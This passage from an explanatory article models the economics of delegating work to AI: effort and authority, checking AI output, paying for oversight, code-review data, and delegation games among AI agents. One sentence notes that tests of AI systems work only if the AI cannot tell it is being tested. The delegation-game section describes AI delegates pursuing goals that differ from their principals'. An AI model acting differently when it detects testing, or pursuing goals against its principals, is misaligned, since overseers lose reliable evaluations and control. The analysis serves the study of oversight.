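The same error reverses a conclusion about how strongly effort responds to incentives. Athey and colleagues let the cost of effort e be e^(1+γ)/(1 + γ), where a higher γ means that effort responds less, and they conclude that the AI should decide if γ is not too high. With the ratio corrected, the AI should decide if γ is high enough. This makes more sense, since a bank loses less by taking authority away from someone who will work almost as hard without it.

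For a worked example, let α = 0.9, β = 0.5, E = 0.3 and B = b = 1, with cost e²/2. The employee's favourite is nearly as good for the bank as its own, but the bank's favourite is worth only half as much to her as hers. If she decides, her effort is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85, and the bank gets

0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.81.

If the AI decides, her effort is 0.7, and the bank gets

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.741.

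Without an AI, she always learns the payoffs, and the bank gets 0.9.

| | Effort | Bank's payoff | Employee's payoff | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.00 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 1.400 |
| Employee decides, AI advises | 0.85 | 0.810 | 0.511 | 1.321 |
| AI decides | 0.70 | 0.741 | 0.395 | 1.136 |

The bank is worse off with the AI, even though the AI costs nothing and is never wrong when it has an answer. When the employee decides, she now misses the answer 15% of the time, and the AI makes up for less than a third of those misses. She gains slightly because she does less work and can fall back on the AI. When the AI decides, both she and the bank are worse off than they would be without it.

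With these numbers, the AI should have the final say only if it is at least 87.5% reliable. An AI that is 30% reliable should have the final say only if effort responds much less to incentives, with γ at about 4 instead of 1.

### Does the bank want a more reliable AI?

In the example, the bank's payoff under AI authority is E + 0.9(1 − E)². As the AI's reliability, E, rises from zero, this payoff falls from 0.9 to a low of 0.722 at 44%, and returns to 0.9 only at 2 − 1/α, or about 89%. If the employee decides, the AI has to be 90% reliable for the bank to do as well as it would without one. The bank should therefore do without an AI until it can buy one that is about 89% reliable, and then let the AI decide.

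Giving the AI the final say may leave the employee much worse off. With a 90% reliable AI in charge, the bank gets 0.909 and she gets 0.455. If she kept the final say and used the same AI for advice, the bank would get 0.900 and she would get 0.601. The bank gains 0.009 by taking the decision away from her, and she loses 0.146. This is over-delegation because it benefits the bank but lowers their combined payoff. In this example, the combined payoff is higher with the employee deciding at every level of AI reliability, because her favourite option is worth a combined 1.9 and the bank's is worth 1.5.

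The example is unfavorable to the AI, though, because it assumes that an employee working alone always finds the answer, and few do. With this cost of effort, an employee working alone learns the payoffs with probability b. If b is 0.6, the bank gets 0.54 without an AI, 0.606 if the employee decides with advice from the 30% AI, and 0.565 if that AI decides, so the AI helps under either arrangement. This AI helps the bank if b is below about 0.77 when the employee decides, or below about 0.65 when the AI decides. A bank should therefore find out how often its employees get the answer unaided before it worries that an AI might reduce their effort.

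### Four kinds of AI

Athey and colleagues classify AIs by who has the final say and by whether the principal would want a better AI.

| | Principal wants a better AI | Principal wants a worse AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides | Replacement AI | Unreliable AI |
| Employee decides | Augmentation AI | Antagonistic AI |

A replacement AI is reliable enough to make the decision itself, and each improvement brings the principal closer to not needing the employee. An augmentation AI advises an employee whose interests are close to the principal's and whose effort doesn't fall much as the AI improves. Miller (2020), reporting on the model for Stanford, gives the example of a system that ranks loan applications but leaves the lending decisions to people. The employee with b = 0.6 is a case of augmentation, since the bank's payoff keeps rising as the AI that advises her improves.

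The bank might choose an AI less reliable than the best available, to keep the employee working on the cases the AI cannot solve. With b at 1 or below and the costs used here, this never raises the bank's payoff. Its payoff with the AI in charge falls and then rises with reliability, so it should choose either the best AI it can get or none. A less reliable AI can be the better choice if the employee is very keen. If b is 1.5, she finds the answer every time until the AI's reliability passes one third. With the AI in charge, the bank then gets 0.933 at a reliability of one third and 0.914 at 90%. But the bank would have to convince her that the AI was that unreliable, because her effort depends on the reliability she expects.

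An antagonistic AI recommends projects that the employee dislikes, so that she works harder to avoid having to accept them. Take the employee with b = 0.6 again. The bank's favourite is worth 1 to the bank and 0.3 to her. Suppose the AI instead recommends a project worth 0.8 to the bank and nothing to her. Her effort rises from 0.51 to 0.6, and the bank's payoff rises from 0.606 to 0.636. Her own payoff falls from 0.220 to 0.180, so the total is slightly lower. (The same AI would also be worth making more reliable, so the four types overlap.)

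Miller reports a less contrived case from Athey, in which hiring managers prefer people who look like them. An AI trained on their past decisions would copy the bias and keep them happy. If the firm trained an unbiased AI but gave the managers the final say, they might read every application to make a case for the candidates they prefer. The firm would get more effort from them, but not the fairer hiring it wanted. If the AI could overrule them, hiring would be fairer, but the managers would have less reason to read the applications.

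### Could pay or job design do better?

Making an AI worse on purpose is a strange way to motivate someone. Athey and colleagues leave out pay and job design to focus on authority, but their model is simple enough to try both in it.

In the main example, the employee's effort is 0.85 when she is in charge. A bonus of 0.15 each time she shows that she has learned the payoffs would bring her effort back to 1, but the bank would spend 0.15 to recover the 0.09 it lost by introducing the AI, leaving it with 0.75. Smaller bonuses lose money too, because most of each bonus rewards discoveries she would have made anyway. The bank can get that money back by lowering her fixed salary. With the 0.15 bonus, a salary cut of 0.15 leaves both sides exactly where they were without the AI. If salaries can fall, changing her pay can therefore do as well as removing the AI, but no better, because the AI adds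 nothing when the employee always finds the answer.

Changing the order of the work does better than either. In the model, the employee chooses her effort before she knows whether the AI has found the answer. Suppose instead that the bank runs the AI first, acts on its answer if it has one, and gives the employee only the cases it could not solve. She then has nothing to fall back on, so she works as hard on those cases as she would without an AI. The bank gets

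0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.93,

which is more than under any arrangement in the table of payoffs above. The employee gets 0.5, the same as without the AI. With the less keen employee, the bank gets 0.678, compared with 0.636 from the antagonistic AI.

For all values of α, β, b and E, the bank does at least as well this way as with either arrangement in the original model or with no AI. A more reliable AI never makes the bank worse off. The effort problem therefore seems to come more from the timing than from the AI's quality. This solution requires an AI that can tell when it has found the right answer, which is an assumption of the model.

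### Do people work less when an AI helps?

The best evidence comes from *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), which reports an online fact-checking experiment. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia pages were true. They could search the web, and they usually also saw an estimate, from an AI built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, of the probability that the statement was true. Each correct answer earned 35 cents, and more accurate participants' probability estimates raised their chance of winning $20. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each, always with the AI's assessment. In the second, a new group judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five arrangements.

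Seeing the AI's assessment reduced effort, as the model predicts. Time per statement fell from 48.3 to 44.6 seconds. The share of statements for which participants used outside sources fell from 69% to 63%, and the share for which they clicked on a search link fell from 42% to 37%. These are drops of roughly 8% to 11%. Effort fell most where the AI was most confident. When the AI put the chance of truth above 75%, participants spent 7 seconds less than they did without its assessment. When it put the chance between 25% and 75%, they spent only 1 second less, a difference too small to distinguish from noise. In the first stage, participants spent about 40% less time on statements that the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated as equally likely to be true or false, though some of that gap may be because the statements rated as certainly true were easier.

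The lost effort did little damage. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that it made participants' own judgement, before they took account of the AI, only 0.1 percentage points less accurate on average. The loss was 2.7 points on statements that the AI was confident were false. Overall, people were more accurate with the AI's assessment than without it:

| Who decided | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's assessment | 68.9% |
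| People, with the AI's assessment | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its assessment | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its assessment | 74.9% |

The most accurate arrangements are close to the one that worked best in the model. The AI decides what it can, and people decide the rest. In the most accurate one, people decided only when the AI put the chance that a statement was true between 33% and 69%. Showing them the AI's assessment of those statements added almost nothing to accuracy. There was also no sign that a vaguer AI would have worked better, so these results don't support the case for an unreliable AI.

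People did worse than the AI alone mainly because they gave too much weight to what they had found out themselves. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this mistake would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while giving the AI's assessment its proper weight would add only 0.1. The employee in the model makes neither mistake. Real employees may therefore cost a bank more by overruling a good AI than by slacking.

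The experiment is only a partial test of the model. Participants saw the AI's assessment before they started work, whereas the employee in the model hears from the AI afterwards. No arrangement let the AI overrule participants after they had worked on a statement, so the experiment shows how effort responds to a helpful AI, but not to losing the final say. Participants were also paid for accuracy, so they had no reason to prefer one answer over another except that they thought it was correct.

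People have less to add when the AI is newer. In an August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access, replaced GPT-4o and people responded to its assessments as they did to GPT-4o's. The AI alone would get 86.4% of statements right. The best way of dividing cases between people and the AI would get 86.7% right, with people deciding 14% of cases, down from about 45% with GPT-4o. If people made every decision with the AI's help, they would get 83.0% right.

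An earlier and better-known experiment is harder to interpret. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick out the applicants who were good at mathematics. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned each recruiter to work without an AI or with one that was about 75%, 85% or nearly 100% accurate, and told those with an AI what accuracy to expect. The 75% and 85% AIs were prediction algorithms that software engineers had built for an earlier study, not language models. The nearly perfect one simply passed on the applicants' actual test results.

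Recruiters with no AI spent an average of 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 75% AI spent about 10 seconds longer, and those with the 85% AI spent about as long as those with none. As in the model, people worked less with the better AI than with the worse one. The model also predicts that any AI should reduce effort, but the 75% AI increased it. The recruiters may have spent the extra time checking its advice, which the employee in the model never needs to do because the AI's answers are always right. The number of times recruiters clicked to reveal more of an application did not differ significantly between the groups.

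The evidence is weak for Dell'Acqua's most quoted result, that the worse AI led to better decisions. Recruiters made the right choice 72.3% of the time without an AI, about 74.4% with the 85% AI and about 75.4% with the 75% AI, and the last two figures are too close to tell apart. Recruiters with the worse AI did better only on a score that also counted how confident they were, and that difference was borderline significant. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the instructions for the two AIs differed in several small ways, such as "very well" instead of "well", so it is unclear what the recruiters were responding to.

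Collins instead concludes from the same numbers that an employer who cared only about accuracy should have let the better AI decide rather than buying the worse one. The recruiters would have been right 85% of the time if they had simply followed the 85% AI, but the decisions they made with its help were about 10 percentage points less accurate.

Neither experiment varied how much people earned for being right, so they can't show whether paying more for it would restore the lost effort more cheaply than changing the AI. Dell'Acqua suggests that stronger incentives might help, and Agarwal and colleagues leave for later work how to design pay and AI advice together.

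### When automation moves authority up to the principal

Automation can also change which people make decisions, even when the machines make none. Dogan, Jacquillat and Yildirim (2019), in *Strategic Automation and Decision-making Authority*, give the example of an executive at Ford who has to choose how far to favour electric cars over petrol ones. The manager of the electric division knows more about how well its cars are likely to do, but cares more about that division than about the rest of the firm. The executive can let the manager decide, or make the decision herself with less information.

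In the model, the petrol division always does best with no change. The electric division does best with a change of size t, between 0 and 1, and only the manager knows t. The further the chosen change is from what suits a division, the less likely its workers are to be highly productive. Automated tasks produce the same output whatever change is chosen. The executive has limited capacity for automation and decides how to divide it between the two divisions.

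If the executive makes the choice, she should automate the electric division, because its results then depend less on the information she lacks. If the manager makes the choice, the executive should automate the petrol division to protect it from his bias. Both uses of automation help, but Dogan and colleagues find that more automation favours keeping the decision with the executive.

Their model implies that, with no automation, the executive should delegate if the manager gives the petrol division's profits more than a third of the weight he gives his own. If she can automate half of one division's tasks, that threshold rises to 0.4. A manager whose weight is 0.35 would then lose his authority, even though the machines do the work of people below him and none of his own. Automating that work makes what he knows less valuable to the executive.

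This result leaves out the central effect in the model of Athey and colleagues. The manager knows t from the start, so he doesn't put in less effort when the executive takes the decision away from him. If he had to work to find out what his division needed, he would have less reason to do so once she was deciding, and that would count against centralizing.

In an extension, Dogan and colleagues have the manager advise an executive, who makes the decision. Automating the manager's division makes his advice less informative than any other use of automation would. The executive should still automate it, because the benefit of needing less of his information outweighs the loss from less informative advice. They also find that automation can replace incentive pay. The more the executive can automate, the less likely she is to use a contract to bring the manager's preferences closer to hers.

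## Delegating work and checking the result

An employee often decides for herself how much of her work an AI does. A loan officer assessing an application can write the assessment herself, have an AI write it and check the result, or sign what the AI wrote without reading it. The bank sees the assessment and may later learn whether the loan was sound, but it doesn't see which of these she did. Unlike the AI in the last section, the AI in these models sometimes gives a wrong answer, and nobody knows the answer is wrong until someone checks it.

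### Three ways to do a task

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, let the employee choose two things: d, the probability that she gives a task to the AI, and s, the effort she puts into checking what comes back, from 0 to 1. She gets a task right with probability p_w and the AI does with probability p_a. If the AI is wrong, her checking finds the error with probability φ(s), which is zero without effort and rises by less with each extra unit. She then redoes the task by hand. A delegated task therefore succeeds with probability

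p_a + (1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w.

Working by hand costs her C. If she delegates, her only cost is the checking, plus C whenever she finds an error. The bank has more at stake in each success or failure than she does, and it bears only part of her costs, for example through extra pay for a heavier workload.

In the paper's illustrative numbers, the employee is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%, so delegating without checking makes failure 10 percentage points more likely. Success rather than failure is worth 14 to her and 26 to the bank, and the bank bears 30% of her costs. If C is what the work costs her, she gains C − 1.4 by delegating without checking, and the bank gains 0.3C − 2.6. She wants to delegate if C is above 1.4. The bank would agree only if C were above about 8.7, which never happens in this example because C is at most 5.

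Suppose C is 2. If she delegates without checking, she gains 0.6 and the bank loses 2.0. This is over-delegation, because together they are 1.4 worse off.

Whether she checks the AI's work depends on how good she is at checking. With C at 2, catching an AI error is worth 8.5 to her after accounting for redoing the task. The AI makes an error 35% of the time, so perfect checking would be worth about 3 per task. If the first bit of checking isn't worth the effort, she doesn't check at all. This leaves three regimes. She works by hand if delegation isn't worthwhile even with the best amount of checking, delegates without checking if delegation is worthwhile but checking isn't, and otherwise delegates and checks.

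### Same AI, different results

Suppose the bank has two employees whose work costs them 2 per task each. At full effort, one would find 17% of the AI's errors and the other would find 62%. Before the bank had an AI, it had no reason to care about this difference and valued the two equally.

| | Either employee, no AI | Weak checker with AI | Strong checker with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking effort | – | 0 | 0.74 |
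| Tasks done correctly | 75% | 65% | 79% |
| Employee's payoff | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Bank's payoff | 6.9 | 4.9 | 8.3 |

If the bank's minimum standard is 6.4, as in the paper, the weak checker no longer meets it, but someone else may now qualify. An employee whose work costs her 4 per task is worth 6.3 to the bank without an AI, but 7.8 with one if she checks as well as the strong checker.

A bank can be worse off with an AI even if its employees check the AI's work. At these costs, an employee starts to check once she could find about 25% of errors at full effort, but the bank remains worse off than without the AI until she could find about 43%.

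Each delegated task brings the employee the same expected gain or loss, so she delegates either everything or nothing, and the switch from one regime to another is sudden. A better AI can therefore lower the bank's payoff. Suppose the weak checker's work costs her only 1. She does it by hand when the AI is 65% accurate. If the bank upgrades to a 70% AI, she delegates everything unchecked, her success rate falls from 75% to 70%, and the bank's payoff falls from 7.2 to 6.2. The bank gains from her using the AI only once it is about 74% accurate.

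Real employees rarely switch this abruptly, and Huang and colleagues also consider partial delegation. They add a cost of 0.1d² for fitting the AI into the employee's routine, where d is the share of work she delegates, so each additional share costs more than the last. A weak checker whose work costs her 1.5 gains only 0.1 per delegated task before this cost, so she now delegates half her tasks, and the bank loses 1.1 instead of 2.2. The employee whose work costs 2 gains enough that she still delegates everything. Partial delegation makes the change gradual and reduces the gains and losses where she delegates only some of her work, but it doesn't bring her interests closer to the bank's.

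Paying for results is expensive here. The bank would have to add 6 to the reward for each success to make the weak checker with a cost of 2 go back to working by hand. That would cost 4.5 per task on average and recover only 2.0. If the bank can observe checking, it can pay for it directly. Paying her 0.2 per unit of effort would lower the error-finding rate at which she starts to check from 25% to 21%, but the weak checker's rate is still below that.

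There is little evidence yet on how well the model fits real work. Huang and colleagues apply it to one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without an AI. The clinician got 17 cases completely right alone and 15 with the AI, but took about a third less time with the AI. Under the model, one would expect this pattern from a weak checker, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance.

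### When failures are hard to predict

The employee in this model knows how accurate the AI is. In practice, an AI can do one task very well and fail at another that looks almost the same. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) studies users who know an AI's average quality but not where it fails. Gans represents tasks as points on a line. The AI has the right answer at scattered points and estimates the answers in between, so its errors tend to be largest in the middle of wide gaps.

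Suppose an AI answer is worth 1 − v/q to the organisation, where v is the expected squared error and q measures how much error the organisation can tolerate. If the employee does the task herself, the organisation gets 0. Let R be q divided by the average v over the tasks she faces. Delegating without checking is worth 1 − 1/R on average, so the organisation gains only if R is greater than 1.

The employee also saves effort worth c on each task she delegates, so she delegates whenever

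1 − 1/R ≥ −c, which means R ≥ 1/(1 + c).

When R is between 1/(1 + c) and 1, she delegates even though the organisation expects a loss. If c is 0.25, this happens for R between 0.8 and 1. When R is 0.9, the organisation loses 0.11 per task and she saves 0.25.

Gans calls this over-delegation, but the employee saves more than the organisation loses, so their combined payoff rises. The organisation could let her delegate, lower her pay a little, and leave both better off. This works because the employee in his model counts the organisation's losses in full. If she counted only half of them, she would delegate whenever R was above 0.67. At R = 0.7, the organisation would lose 0.43 to save her 0.25 of effort, and the combined payoff would fall.

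Uneven performance makes this harder for the organisation to notice. Suppose that the gaps between the points the AI knows are alternately 2 and 8 units long. The average gap is 5. But the long gaps cover 80% of the line, so the average task falls in a gap of length

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8.

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A benchmark with one question per gap would give an average error of 5, while the employee encounters an average error of 6.8. In general, the average error she encounters is (1 + CV²) times the benchmark average, where CV is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. Here CV is 0.6, so the ratio is 1.36.

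An organisation that relies on the benchmark will work out R from the wrong average. With c still at 0.25, the results are:

| Unevenness (CV) | Benchmark R needed for the organisation to gain | Benchmark R at which she delegates at its expense |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 to 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.36 | 1.09 to 1.36 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.60 to 2 |

With a CV of 1, which randomly scattered points produce, an AI that scores 1.8 on the benchmark seems to be worth 0.44 per task but actually loses 0.11. The range in the last column is twice as wide as with no unevenness, but if it is measured by the errors the employee actually meets, it is 0.8 to 1 in every row. Unevenness hides the loss from the organisation without making the employee any keener to delegate. The organisation could avoid the mistake by testing the AI on a random sample of its employees' own tasks.

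Unevenness also makes checking more valuable. Suppose the organisation breaks even on an average gap of 6 and the error is constant within each gap. Unchecked delegation then loses 0.13 per task. If the employee could tell which tasks fall in short gaps and delegate only those, the organisation would gain 0.13. Checking is therefore worth up to 0.27 per task compared with unchecked delegation, which is the comparison Gans makes. For an organisation that can stop using the AI, checking is worth at most 0.13 per task.

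### Paying people to catch rare errors

As an AI improves, it makes fewer errors, and paying someone to look for them becomes more expensive. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon called this the human-AI contracting paradox in a 2025 paper of that name. Yin, Su and Li prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026).

Suppose the AI is wrong with probability p, and an employee who makes an effort e between 0 and 1 catches a share e of its errors, at a cost to her of e²/2. The bank can't see her effort, so it pays her r for each correct result. A small increase in effort raises her chance of being paid by only p times that increase, because her effort affects the result only when the AI is wrong. She therefore chooses e = rp, and the bank must pay r = e/p to get effort e.

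Suppose that the bank wants her to catch half the errors, which costs her 0.125 in effort per task.

| AI error rate | Average pay per task | Loss per error at which checking is worth the pay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.8 | 95 |
| 1% | 50 | about 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 500 | about 1,000,000 |

Almost all of this pay is rent, meaning pay above the cost of her effort. The bank pays her for the many results that the AI would have got right without her. The loss in the last column rises even faster than the pay because a better AI also leaves fewer errors to catch.

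Faced with these costs, a firm may hold back from adopting better AI, stop checking and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's work. The last option sounds odd, but it follows from the same arithmetic. If each error costs the bank 10,000 and the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the bank can pay 10 per task and have every error caught. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the bank faces a cost of about 100 per task whether it pays for checking or accepts the errors. Accepting the errors becomes as cheap as 10 only when the error rate falls to 0.1%. (The example leaves out any work the AI saves, which would count in its favour.)

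Much of this depends on pay never being negative. If the AI were wrong 1% of the time and the bank could fine the employee 50 for each error she missed, she would make the same effort and expect to pay only 0.25 per task in fines. But few employees could or would accept fines as large as a very reliable AI would require. More elaborate bonuses don't solve the problem either. Yin and colleagues show that under any scheme that rewards accuracy alone, the pay needed to keep people checking grows without limit as p approaches zero, although the lower bound they prove for complicated schemes grows much more slowly than 1/p.

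Their solution is for the bank to plant wrong AI answers in a small share of the employee's tasks and pay her a bonus for each one she corrects. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error and the bonus is 10, her effort is 0.5 no matter how rarely the AI fails on its own. She earns an average of 0.25 per task, compared with 50 under the accuracy scheme at a 1% error rate. This works only if she can't tell planted errors from real ones, much as the tests of AI systems described earlier work only if the AI can't tell it is being tested.

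The Wharton summary also recommends AI that is predictably good at some tasks and predictably bad at others, since people then know which work to check. In Gans's model too, uneven performance is harmful mainly when users can't tell which tasks the AI does well and which it does badly.

### When output grows faster than checking

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) extends the argument to the whole economy by comparing the cost of having an AI do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. Computing power and accumulated knowledge keep pushing down the cost of doing the task. The cost of verification falls much more slowly, because it depends on human time and experience, and on how long a decision's consequences take to appear. The share of AI output that people can afford to check therefore shrinks. Early uses of AI, such as chat, images and short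 pieces of code, spread quickly partly because a person could judge the result in seconds.

A firm in this position may do best to use unchecked AI output, because it keeps the savings while other people bear some of the harm from hidden errors. Competitors do the same, so a firm that insists on checking everything falls behind. There may also be fewer people able to check AI output, because people used to learn how by doing the routine work that AI now does.

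The argument is weakest where machines can check work cheaply and well. Catalini and colleagues reply that an AI checking another AI's work may miss the same errors and so create false confidence. How often this happens is an empirical question, and it probably differs a lot between, say, code with thorough tests and a judgement about a borrower's character.

Software development offers some of the best evidence, because companies record who wrote each code change and who reviewed it. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed per month.

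| | Before or around the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company reached its goal. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't get there by splitting their work into smaller pieces. In the researchers' main estimate, adopting AI and continuing to use it raised a developer's output about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of it was due to AI.

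Total volume grew 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. This looks more like the fixed capacity in Catalini and colleagues' argument than like employees deciding that checking AI work isn't worth the effort. He and colleagues also compared changes by the same developer in the same month, and found that those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review and drew about 9% more comments.

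*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that people reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. But by June 2026 human comments per line of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for other changes, so reviewers were giving less attention to both. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) finds no sign that using AI for review removes the difficulty of handling more changes, and 89% of the developers surveyed said they check whether the AI's review comments are valid.

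Less human review did not lead to a visible rise in failures at the company with the 802 developers. Pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly as a share of the total. Their number per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4, while all pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

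This is reasonable evidence against a sudden, large increase in obvious faults. It is much weaker evidence that the checking was good enough, because a change is reversed only if someone notices the fault and chooses to undo the change instead of patching it. Suppose 4% of changes contain a serious fault and developers notice and undo half of them, for a reversal rate of 2%. If weaker review raises the share of faulty changes to 5%, and people who know the code less well undo only 40% of them, the rate is still 2%. It would also stay at 2% if the AI reviewers caught everything people used to catch, or if the reviews that disappeared had never caught much.

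Rare failures are even harder to detect from the reversal rate. If disastrous faults went from one change in 10,000 to two, the rate would rise by at most 0.01 percentage points, yet those may be the faults that justify review. The study doesn't measure security incidents or how hard the code has become to maintain. Its data on review by people and automated tools start only once a developer has submitted a change, so they can't show how carefully developers read the AI's code before submitting it. Huang and colleagues model that earlier check.

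In the study, AI-labelled pull requests were about 6 percentage points less likely than others to be reversals, which means developers seldom used AI to undo a change. The figure doesn't measure how often they later undid changes that AI had written. A company could measure its checking directly by planting known errors in a sample of changes before review and counting how many its human and automated reviewers find.

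## When several people each send an AI delegate

If the bank's competitors also let AIs make their lending decisions, each bank's results depend on AIs it did not choose. When one bank's AI relaxes its standards, the other banks may lose customers unless their AIs do the same. A bank could therefore do badly even with complete control of its own AI.

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models several people each sending an AI delegate as a delegation game, which consists of two games with the same moves. Only the AIs make moves, each pursuing its own objective in the first game. Those moves also determine their principals' payoffs in the second.

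In the paper's example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn (A) and a beachfront road (B). A car's payoff is 6 on route A and 2 on route B. If both take the same route, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on A or 2 on B. The passengers have different tastes, and the first likes the sea view.

| First car, second car | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
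| A, B | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| B, A | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| B, B | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car does better on A whatever the other does, so both take it, and the passengers get 2 and 3. They would have got 4 and 6 if the first car had taken the beachfront road. The principals' welfare, here their average payoff, is 2.5 when it could have been 5.

### Four measures

Sourbut and colleagues distinguish failures of control, where an AI doesn't do what its principal wants, from failures of cooperation, where the AIs work badly together. Either kind of failure can come from conflicting preferences or from a lack of ability, which gives four things to measure.

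Individual alignment compares an AI's preferences with its principal's. The raw payoffs are not comparable, because doubling them all or adding 5 to each would leave the preferences unchanged. In the example, Sourbut and colleagues therefore subtract the midpoint of each player's payoffs and divide by half their range, so that every set runs from −1 to 1. If D is the largest gap between the AI's rescaled payoffs and its principal's, then

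individual alignment = 1 − D/2.

In the order of the table, the first car's rescaled payoffs are 0, 1, −0.33 and −1, and its passenger's are −1, 0, 1 and 0. The largest gap is 1.33, in the third row, so their alignment is 0.33. The second car's alignment with its passenger is 0.83. (The general definition allows other ways of measuring distance. With the straight-line distance used in the simulations, alignment is zero only when the two want exactly opposite things.)

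Individual capability is how well an AI pursues its own objective, given what the other AIs do:

individual capability = (payoff achieved − worst available) / (best available − worst available).

If the second car takes A, the first car gets 3 from the better route and 2 from the other. If it picks the better route nine times in ten, it averages 2.9, so its capability is 0.9.

Collective alignment is how far the AIs agree with one another. Let mᵢ be half the range of AI i's payoffs. Adding up the AIs' centred payoffs for each outcome and dividing by the sum of the mᵢ gives a rescaled payoff for the group. If Dᵢ is the largest gap between AI i's rescaled payoffs and the group's, then

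collective alignment = 1 − (Σ mᵢDᵢ) / (Σ mᵢ).

This is 0.33 for the cars and 0.63 for the passengers, so the passengers agree with each other more than their cars do.

Collective capability is the share of the possible gains from cooperation that the AIs can be relied on to achieve. In an equilibrium, no AI can do better by changing only its own choice. Let w₀ be the AIs' average payoff in the worst equilibrium and w* the highest average they could reach. AIs that make no individual mistakes and have collective capability CC average at least

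w₀ + CC × (w* − w₀).

For the cars, w₀ is 3 and w* is 4, so a collective capability of one half guarantees an average of 3.5. The guarantee is the same whether they use messages, promises or traffic rules.

### How much the principals can lose

The principals' loss is the gap between the best average payoff they could have had and the one they get. Sourbut and colleagues prove that with n principals it is at most

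(4K/n) Σ Mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(w₀ − wₑ) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R.

The first part is the loss from misalignment. IAᵢ is the alignment between principal i and its AI, and Mᵢ is half the range of principal i's payoffs, so misalignment matters more for a principal whose payoffs have a wider range. K depends on the distance measure and is 1 in the example.

The part in square brackets is the AIs' own loss. Their mistakes can lower the worst equilibrium average from w₀ to wₑ, and they lose a share of the gap between w₀ and w* when they cooperate poorly. The factor r converts these losses into the principals' units. R accounts for the AIs giving some principals more or less weight than the principals' own payoffs would.

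If r is set to 2/3, misalignment contributes 2.33 to the bound for the two cars, poor cooperation contributes 0.67, the weights contribute 0.67, and mistakes contribute 0. The bound is therefore 3.67, and the actual loss is 2.5.

Better alignment would probably solve the problem here. B is never worse than A for the first passenger, and A is never worse than B for the second, so cars that shared their passengers' preferences would probably take B and A respectively. Better cooperation alone might not be enough, because the cars would split up but have no preference about which of them took the beachfront road. The passengers average 5 if the first car takes it and only 3 if the second does.

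Perfectly obedient AIs can still produce a bad outcome. Suppose two banks each delegate the choice of lending standards to an AI that has exactly the bank's goals and never makes a mistake. Each bank earns 0.95 if both keep strict standards and 0.05 if both relax them. If only one relaxes, it earns 1 and the other earns 0. Relaxing earns each bank more whatever the other does, so both AIs relax and each bank earns 0.05. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Sourbut and colleagues show that with payoffs of this kind, the welfare loss can be arbitrarily close to the whole range of possible welfare.

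Agreement among the AIs doesn't guarantee a good result either. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name an amount and both receive the lower one, with a small bonus for whoever named it and a small penalty for the other. They agree almost completely that high amounts are better. But each has a reason to name slightly less than the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to name the lowest amount allowed.

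Even AIs that are aligned and cooperate perfectly may serve one principal at another's expense. Suppose two assistants are choosing a meeting time. The first principal values Monday at 3 and Tuesday at 0, while the second values Monday at 0 and Tuesday at 5. The first assistant's payoffs are double its principal's, which doesn't affect its alignment. The assistants add up their own payoffs, get 6 for Monday and 5 for Tuesday, and choose Monday. Neither principal could do better without the other doing worse, but the principals' total payoff is 3 instead of 5. A principal might therefore gain from an AI that exaggerates how much everything matters.

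Sourbut and colleagues tested the bound on random games with about ten outcomes, setting three of the measures to 0.9 and varying the fourth. The principals' welfare rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to the ease of coordinating in small games. The pattern held in games with up to about 1,000 outcomes, although the bound became looser. These simulations test the mathematics, not the behaviour of any real AI, since the researchers assigned the capabilities themselves.

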